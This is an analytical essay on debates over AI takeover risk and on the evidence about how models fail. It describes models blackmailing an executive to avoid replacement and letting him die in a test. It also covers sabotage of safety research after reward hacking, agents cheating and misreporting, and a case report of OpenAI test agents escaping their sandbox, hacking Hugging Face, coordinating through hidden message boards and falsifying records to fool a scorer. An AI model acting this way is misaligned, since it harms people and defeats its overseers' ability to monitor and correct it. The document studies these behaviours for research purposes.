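Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give great power to a system that took its instructions too literally. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. Like Thorstad's test of GPT-4o, this argument works better against stories about misunderstood orders than against Cotra's scenario of a patient, deceptive model. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering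 problem that developers already test for. They may be right, but that doesn't show that engineers will solve it in time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic misalignment. They doubt that these harms would be existential, and they accept that a takeover would be worse if it happened. Their argument against prioritizing takeover risk therefore rests mostly on their view that a takeover is unlikely.

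### Resilience

They recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict in detail. Governments could fund research on risks, require companies to report failures, protect whistleblowers and help software developers use AI to find flaws. These measures would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives.

Other policies force a choice between preventing loss of control and preventing misuse. Restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear people will abuse. Publishing models would spread that power and help defenders, but could release something nobody can control. The journalist Derek Thompson argued that extraordinary restrictions on releases are justified because even AI's developers can't predict its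 dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that controls on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI, and they think rival states can match the leading models within months.

They also reject using estimates such as Carlsmith's to settle these choices. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past AI takeovers to count and no precise model of how one would happen. This is a fair criticism of such estimates, but a government that refuses to estimate the probability must still decide how much to spend on prevention, and any budget implies a rough judgement about the risk.

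### Systems that do not work

An older criticism starts from what AI products do now. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers often discuss whether a system is ethical or has the right values before asking whether it works. Many systems on the market don't work, some because they are built for impossible tasks, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others fail because engineers built them badly, they encounter unexpected conditions after release, or the seller exaggerated what they could do.

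The remedies are mostly ordinary, including product liability, consumer protection and independent testing. If a welfare office buys software that can't detect fraud, aligning the software more closely with the office's wishes won't help the people it falsely accuses, so the office should stop using it. Jha and colleagues similarly describe predictive policing as a harm from incompetence, which can arise when models learn biased associations or are given a practically impossible task.

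In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Roel Dobbe applied this approach to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that traced accidents to technical causes such as reward hacking and unfamiliar conditions. They compared the paper's categories with real incidents. The categories covered many of the failures, but they found that fully explaining failures such as the Uber crash also required studying the organisations and people around the systems.

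Cotra argues that most safety problems ease as models improve, while the risk of takeover grows. This is a strong objection to using the failures of 2022 as a guide to later systems, but average accuracy can improve faster than reliability. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a proposal to measure the two separately for AI agents because reliability has lagged. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

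People may also trust better models with riskier tasks. A bank that would never let an unreliable agent move money might give a fairly reliable one access to thousands of accounts, making errors rarer but more costly. Greater competence would therefore reduce some accidents but not necessarily total harm. The "hot mess" experiments, described in the next section, test whether more capable models fail by pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically.

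### Normal accidents

Even competent systems can cause disasters without any bad goal. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next too fast for anyone to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

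His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After pumps stopped, a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. They reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Each fault was manageable on its own, and the misleading light was meant to help the operators.

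AI agents could create similar conditions in ordinary businesses. In one shop, an agent might cut a price, a second might mistake the rush of sales for lasting demand and order more stock, and a third might delay wages to pay the supplier. Each would be doing its assigned job. If all this took minutes, the manager might learn of it only when staff complained. A fourth agent supervising the others could help, but it would also add new ways for the system to fail.

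Perrow's critics pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where well-trained staff run complex, fast operations with few serious accidents, so such accidents may be less inevitable than he thought. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) takes a more practical approach from safety engineering, modeling people and machines as one control structure to look for factors that could lead to a loss of control. An investigator using this approach can trace the fault to a manager's decision as easily as to a model's goal.

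Perrow's theory shows that a catastrophe doesn't require an AI system that seeks power. The theory doesn't estimate how often AI accidents would become catastrophic, and most of the accidents he studied did limited damage compared with a permanent loss of human control.

### What changed in 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". An incident the following summer tested both claims. Agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, another AI company, before anyone had deployed the agents to customers.

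Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admitted they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They still think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they no longer describe control as easy, and they now say people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment in new research, usable tools and changes in how companies are run.

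This brings Kapoor and Narayanan closer to researchers who worry about takeover, although the two groups disagree about what to fund next. Kapoor and Narayanan expect control to help more than alignment, and they want defences against particular dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They object to treating every rogue agent as the start of a catastrophe.

They also see support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents attracted wide attention while still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. If dangerous behaviour generally appears in weak forms first, people will have chances to correct it. The incidents show that at least some warnings arrive early, but not that all do, because agents that hid their actions well would be missing from the evidence.

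The same caution applies to the pace of change. Narayanan and Kapoor said in their guide that they were more likely to be wrong if AI became able to improve itself repeatedly, which they then thought was nowhere close. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they announced a research organisation that would, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They reported rapid gains on tasks where success is easy to check, but in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents had written. Fast progress in capabilities doesn't refute the claim that society changes slowly, but it makes that claim less reassuring where an agent can do damage without society changing first.

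### Who benefits from talk of takeover

Some critics add that talk of takeover benefits the companies building AI. In 2023, when OpenAI was promoting its "superalignment" project, an article in The Conversation argued that the idea of alignment casts AI companies as guardians against rogue machines, even though their own products may cause the harm. It also objected that technologists, rather than democratic institutions, were deciding which risks mattered.

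Two 2026 papers applied this criticism to the Hugging Face break-in. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) objected that describing the agents as "going rogue" makes their autonomy look like the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warned that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions may end up supplying the company's defence.

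They are right that blaming a misaligned agent could give a negligent company an excuse, but an agent can be misaligned and its company negligent at the same time. If a dog bites a visitor after its owner left the gate open, the dog's temper and the open gate both help explain the injury. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, but accept that engineers will need more than liability to learn how to prevent the next incident.

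Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, examined a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI development. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but also that each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic and that he wouldn't let his worries delay the company's sale of shares to the public. If so, governments have good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules. But this isn't evidence that Amodei is wrong about the risk, which people can assess separately from his motives.

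Claims about takeover are harder to check than claims about fire, so a speaker's interests rightly affect how much people trust a bare assertion. Those interests matter much less when the speaker gives an argument that others can examine. The idea of takeover is also older than the AI industry. Turing raised it in 1951, when he had no AI company to protect. Interests can also distort judgement in the other direction, because a company that wanted to avoid costly safeguards could profit from dismissing takeover as science fiction.

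A separate objection is that talking about takeover distracts from other problems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepted that extreme risks are possible but recommended addressing more urgent harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argued that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern and policy. A survey experiment described in a later section tested one of these claims.

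### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that would count against their view if they proved false. They expected AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that there is no evolutionary reason for humans to be near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant trained teams with simple software, not unaided brains.

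The predictions can be tested properly only if their terms are precise. For example, if the human team may use ever better AI, an AI competing against it has almost no chance of winning. On persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor discount tests in which people donate a small bonus to charity, because many people give willingly. A chatbot that regularly talked informed adults into decisions that seriously harmed them, when skilled human persuaders could not, would be much stronger evidence against their prediction.

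An agent that escaped well-designed and properly enforced controls would damage their view most, especially if it then stayed hidden for months. A break-in that succeeded because precautions were missing would be weaker evidence. They also expect people to hand over power slowly, which would be less plausible if people rapidly adopted AI for consequential decisions before anyone had shown it to be reliable.

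People who expect a takeover should become less worried if controls keep working as agents grow more capable, even when researchers train agents to defeat them. A long period without takeover attempts would be less informative, because a model waiting for its chance, as Cotra describes, would produce the same record. If inspection methods that reliably found hidden goals planted by researchers found none in ordinary models, that would be much better evidence that those models were safe and not just waiting.

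## Laboratory experiments on whether models pursue unintended goals or make mistakes

The disagreement about takeover is partly about how AI systems go wrong. Researchers can study this directly by putting a model in a controlled situation, running the test many times and recording what it does. Laboratory experiments have produced clear examples of models skilfully doing something their developers did not want, which Jha and colleagues call misdirected competence, and of models simply making mistakes.

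### Blackmail in a fictional company

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues assigned a role at an invented company to each of 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude models. Each model had a harmless business goal and could read company email and send messages without approval. In the best-known version, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In some runs, the company's new direction also conflicted with the model's goal.

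Models from every developer blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors in at least some cases, often despite direct instructions not to. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* reported blackmail rates of 65 to 96 percent for leading models. A more extreme version of the experiment trapped the executive in a server room that was running out of oxygen and let the model cancel the emergency alert. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, DeepSeek-R1 let him die in 94 percent of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement.

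These results look like misdirected competence. To blackmail the executive, a model had to connect two facts from different emails, recognize the leverage this gave it, and write a convincing threat. A merely confused model would rarely do all this, let alone in most runs. The models hardly ever misbehaved when Lynch and colleagues removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, so these pressures contributed to the blackmail.

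The experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues deliberately removed the model's harmless options and made the affair and the replacement plan hard for it to miss. They knew of no such case in a real company. The models also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their rates do not describe the products companies sell now.

A model might also have guessed that it was being tested and done what it thought the researchers wanted. To check, they told Claude Opus 4 to judge first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it wrote that it was a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only doing what it thought the researchers wanted. But the check is not conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation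 may not be what drives its behaviour.

Lynch and colleagues tested whether an agent would turn on a company that was defending its legitimate interests. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) builds on this work by examining what agents do when the company's interests conflict with the law, and reports that some explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime. An agent that destroys evidence for its employer is obedient, so this failure is closer to the machine soldiers of the coup scenarios than to a system seeking power for itself. Training agents to be more loyal to the company might reduce blackmail and make this problem worse.

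### What researchers learned from apes

In the 1970s several teams tried to teach human language to chimpanzees and other apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee named Nim, who learned many signs and seemed to combine them into sentences. When Terrace later studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was often imitating signs his teachers had just made.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see the same weaknesses in research on AI "scheming" as in research on apes. By scheming, they mean covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. The ape researchers read human traits into their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, want researchers to avoid these mistakes and recommend steps towards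 more rigorous work, but do not ask them to abandon the subject.

The blackmail study is only partly open to this criticism. Its transcript of a model threatening an executive is an anecdote, but the study also measures the rate of blackmail over many runs and compares it with runs in which nobody threatens the model. LawAI's commentary answers the objection about human traits in a way many researchers would accept. It describes the models' acts as intentional, without claiming that the models have true intentions or experiences, because the stated threat and the incentives it creates are the best available explanation of what the models did.

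The complaint about theory is harder to answer. A model was trained on many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, and it may be continuing one of them. The executive would be harmed either way, but the explanation affects what researchers should expect elsewhere. A model continuing a familiar story should behave badly mainly in situations that resemble the story. A model with a lasting goal of its own should also pursue it in ordinary situations, including those where nobody has mentioned replacement. Researchers cannot tell the two apart with a single dramatic scenario, however many times they run it.

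### Bad behaviour that spreads

Other researchers changed a model's training and tested what else changed in its behavior, which makes the cause easier to identify. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. These answers included saying that AI should enslave humans and giving dangerous advice.

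The most informative comparison used the same kind of insecure code, but the user asked for it in order to teach a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not develop the broader problem, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The original model seems to have learned something like the character of an assistant who would secretly harm a user, and then applied it to other subjects.

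The new behaviour was competent in that the answers were fluent and on topic. But it was not very consistent, because about four in five answers were acceptable even on the selected questions. Telling a researcher that machines should rule is also very different from planning to bring that about. The experiment shows that narrow training can have broad and unwelcome effects, but it does not establish whether the result is a stable goal.

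Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples on purpose. In a study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether reward hacking during ordinary training could have a similar effect. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that the grading software would treat as success.

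The model learned to cheat, and around the same point in training it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

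A small change to the training instructions, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, prevented most of the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. As with the computer security class in the earlier study, what the model learned depended on whether the context made the behaviour look like a betrayal.

Of these experiments, the one by MacDiarmid and colleagues best supports the step in Cotra's argument from scoring well to more serious misbehaviour. But they made the cheating more likely by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable tasks, and the model was never a product. They also found a simple remedy, which makes the result less alarming for a company that knows to look for it. The finding seems to have held up. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026),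 mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training again moved on to more serious misbehaviour.

### The same error or a different one each time

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary tests many times, rather than situations designed to tempt them, and checked whether the errors followed a pattern. A model that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, whereas a "hot mess" goes wrong in a different way on every attempt and its errors serve no goal.

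Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance, and for squared errors the two add up exactly:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Suppose an agent forecasts a town's peak electricity demand ten times. Bias is the distance between its average forecast and the actual peak. Variance is the average squared distance between each forecast and the average forecast.

| Ten forecasts | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
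|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 every time | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 five times, 110 five times | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 80 five times, 100 five times | 90 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The first two agents are equally inaccurate. An engineer could correct the first by adding 10 to every forecast, but no such correction would help with the second. Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". It measures the kind of errors a model makes, not their number, so a model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time.

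The letters on a multiple-choice test have no average, so for these questions the method averages the probabilities that a model gives to each option. Suppose A is correct and a model answers A four times in ten and B six times. In one version that Hägele and colleagues tried, which uses squared differences between probabilities, the model's squared bias is 0.72 and its variance is 0.48. If the six wrong answers are instead spread evenly over B, C and D, squared bias falls to 0.48 and variance rises to 0.72, while the total stays at 1.2.

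Their main results use a related formula:

Error = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

Here y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities from one attempt, and f̄ is a geometric average of those probabilities over all attempts. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E is the average over attempts. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The different versions gave similar results.

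### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which were current in the summer of 2025. The tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety, including whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. Most tests used at least 30 attempts per question.

The clearest finding was that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might explain this. To check, the researchers compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were much less consistent.

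Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they stayed about as scattered or became slightly more so, though that last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

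When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. An agent that pays invoices can't use this method as easily, because payments can't be repeated and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues therefore predict a future in which AI sometimes causes industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. If they are right, Narayanan and Kapoor's engineering measures would address more of the danger, and Carlsmith's patient, power-seeking agents would be less likely.

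### Whether failures will look like industrial accidents

This prediction drew more criticism than the measurements did. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, objects that the measure doesn't show how dangerous a model is. A model whose rare errors are random scores as highly incoherent, even though it may be extremely effective, and a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent.

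One of the researchers replied in the discussion of the post that such a model would still be better to have. If it ever pursued a goal that nobody trained it to pursue, that goal would probably differ between copies, and within a single copy from one day to the next. This is a reasonable hope for a model whose errors researchers have fully sampled, but less so for one that behaves well whenever it might be in a test. The researcher answered that a deceptive model's errors count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true in principle, but researchers would detect the bias only if the model misbehaved while they were measuring it.

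RobertM also thought the paper overstated its results on model size, since in most experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The researcher defended the narrower claim that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, which the data do support, but accepted that the accompanying blog post had been sloppy and revised it. A co-author agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name for consistency across attempts.

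Even the result about longer reasoning has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the options on a test than a short one can. Answers reached through longer reasoning would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Another commenter thought the finding almost inevitable, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and nobody had a reason to expect more misaligned goals on them, so mistakes would make up a larger share of failures.

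Bias is also a much broader category than misalignment. The small models that imitated a mathematical procedure had high bias because they weren't good enough at it, not because they wanted something else. A system can err consistently without having a goal, like a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Variance also covers different kinds of failure. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that forgets a safety warning after hours of work, one that never looked for the warning, and one that considered it and went ahead anyway. It proposes repeating the warning just before the dangerous step. If the agent then stops, it had probably forgotten. Nobody has run this test on the Hot Mess paper's data, but it would reveal more about causes than the split into bias and variance does.

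In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) warned regulators against relying on the prediction. She worries about models whose answers stay consistent while gradually losing touch with reality, which she calls epistemic drift. Her company sells a way to detect drift, so she has an interest in the problem, but she is right about an important limit of measuring bias, which requires a known correct answer. If one exists, drift shows up as bias. A hospital or bank often has no answer key for the cases it handles today, so bias can't be measured in those cases.

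Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and another that matters more for the question of takeover. Their tests had little room for reward hacking, because the correct answer was what the researchers wanted. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, and they conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. Their results are compatible with those of MacDiarmid and colleagues, since a model may reliably pursue a bad goal that training rewarded, even if it is erratic when it pursues goals it picked up by accident.

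One commenter who defended the paper thought it offered extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI would be more prone to confusion than scheming, which seems about right. People who argue that AI could take over expect capable systems to steadily pursue unintended goals, and these models were not steady on long tasks. But the models were far less capable than the systems that argument concerns, and companies are working hard to make agents reliable over longer periods.

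### Easy questions

More recent models still make simple mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that people find straightforward. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times without tools.

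The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86 percent, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 19 percent.

About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. In 8 percent of cases, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. More reasoning helped considerably with mathematics and text but little with vision. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision.

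This is plain incompetence, since miscounting mugs serves no unintended goal. But the errors were often not random. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, nearly all of it did. Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. If its errors had been random, it would have got sixteen tries in a row right about 70 percent of the time. It did so 92.4 percent of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it reliably failed. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger models make more consistent errors on easy tasks. Consistency alone is therefore poor evidence of a hidden goal.

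Kelly and colleagues deliberately biased the exam against models by keeping only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the results do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. People answered 91 percent of the tested questions correctly, but nobody measured whether they could get sixteen right in a row.

### How often agents cheat

Cheating on a task is closer to misdirected competence, because an agent has to find a shortcut and take it. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

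In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The tracker covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and cheating rates range from 0.8 percent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

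In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent was competently pursuing the wrong goal if it knew the file was in use, but if it hadn't checked, it was careless in a way a human employee might have been. A developer can't tell which problem to fix from a cheating rate that counts both kinds of run.

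Comparing the two sets of results gives a little evidence about whether cheating is just another sign of a weak model. If it were, the models that make the most mistakes should also cheat the most.

| Model | Sixteen correct answers in a row (Kelly and colleagues) | Runs with cheating (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 4.1% |
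| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.8% | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was only slightly more reliable than Gemini 3.8 Flash on the easy questions, but it cheated about one-fifteenth as often. Gemini 4 Neon was much more reliable than either Claude model but cheated about twice as often. Five models and two very different tests can't establish a general rule, but the figures suggest that cheating and making mistakes are partly separate problems.

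The spread in rates also suggests that developers can reduce cheating with present methods. The rates of two Google models differ almost eightfold, and InternetUA notes that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had among the highest. Some of the most capable models cheat very little, which would be hard to explain if training models on rewards inevitably led to cheating.

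But the tracker compares finished products, so it can't show why their cheating rates differ. A developer may have removed faulty tasks from training, penalised cheating or built a model able to solve the tasks honestly. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for companies to train on them, but a model might still recognise a test or cheat too subtly for the graders to notice. A better experiment would change one part of a model's training and measure cheating before and after, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did with their instructions. If even the lowest rate carried over to a service that handled a million tasks a day, agents would cheat on 8,000 of them.

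*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes situations. None of the 25 scenarios tests this view directly. The training experiments give it some support, as does the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

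## A case report on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each in an environment that OpenAI believed was cut off from the internet and from the other agents. Without any person telling them to, some of the agents got out and spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "an attack unlike anything we've seen before" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

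Laboratory experiments do not show whether agents would behave as badly outside a situation that researchers invented. The July 2026 incident also occurred during a test, but the victim was real, and outside investigators could read what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another.

### Two months of missed warnings

The trouble began during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents also found ways to leave messages. In late May an internal team saw one agent doing this and others reaching the internet without permission. The managers who later handled the security response did not understand how significant the messages were.

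In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) describes another missed warning, taken from OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff correctly traced it to the hacking test, but the person on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had set up a new message board.

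The attack on Hugging Face ran from about 10 to 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Agents in OpenAI's tests had meanwhile begun attacking OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of research computers. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down. OpenAI linked the tests to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and made its role public the next day.

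### What the investigators could see

Three outsiders then spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Cotra also wrote the 2022 account of Magma and its model Alex. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their investigation.

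OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They also had the contents of the main message board and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not question the main model involved. They took no payment, but estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

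About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

Each agent's task was to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The people who designed the test did not know that the specified flaw was useless in perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

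Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper that introduced the test, and they believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag that they had obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted their flags at once and received full marks.

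Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
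| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another asked the board for permission to email a stranger but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected. These concerns rarely changed what happened, and more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that three to six agents considered alerting a person, but none tried.

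The agents also put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, although all the false entries the investigators noticed were small trials. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer. They also often tried to get past automated security checks, but they seldom wrote about hiding from people.

### What the investigation leaves uncertain

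The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Those questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. They also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the removals they mention, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions.

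A more unusual weakness is that the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, because there was far too much material for them to read. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

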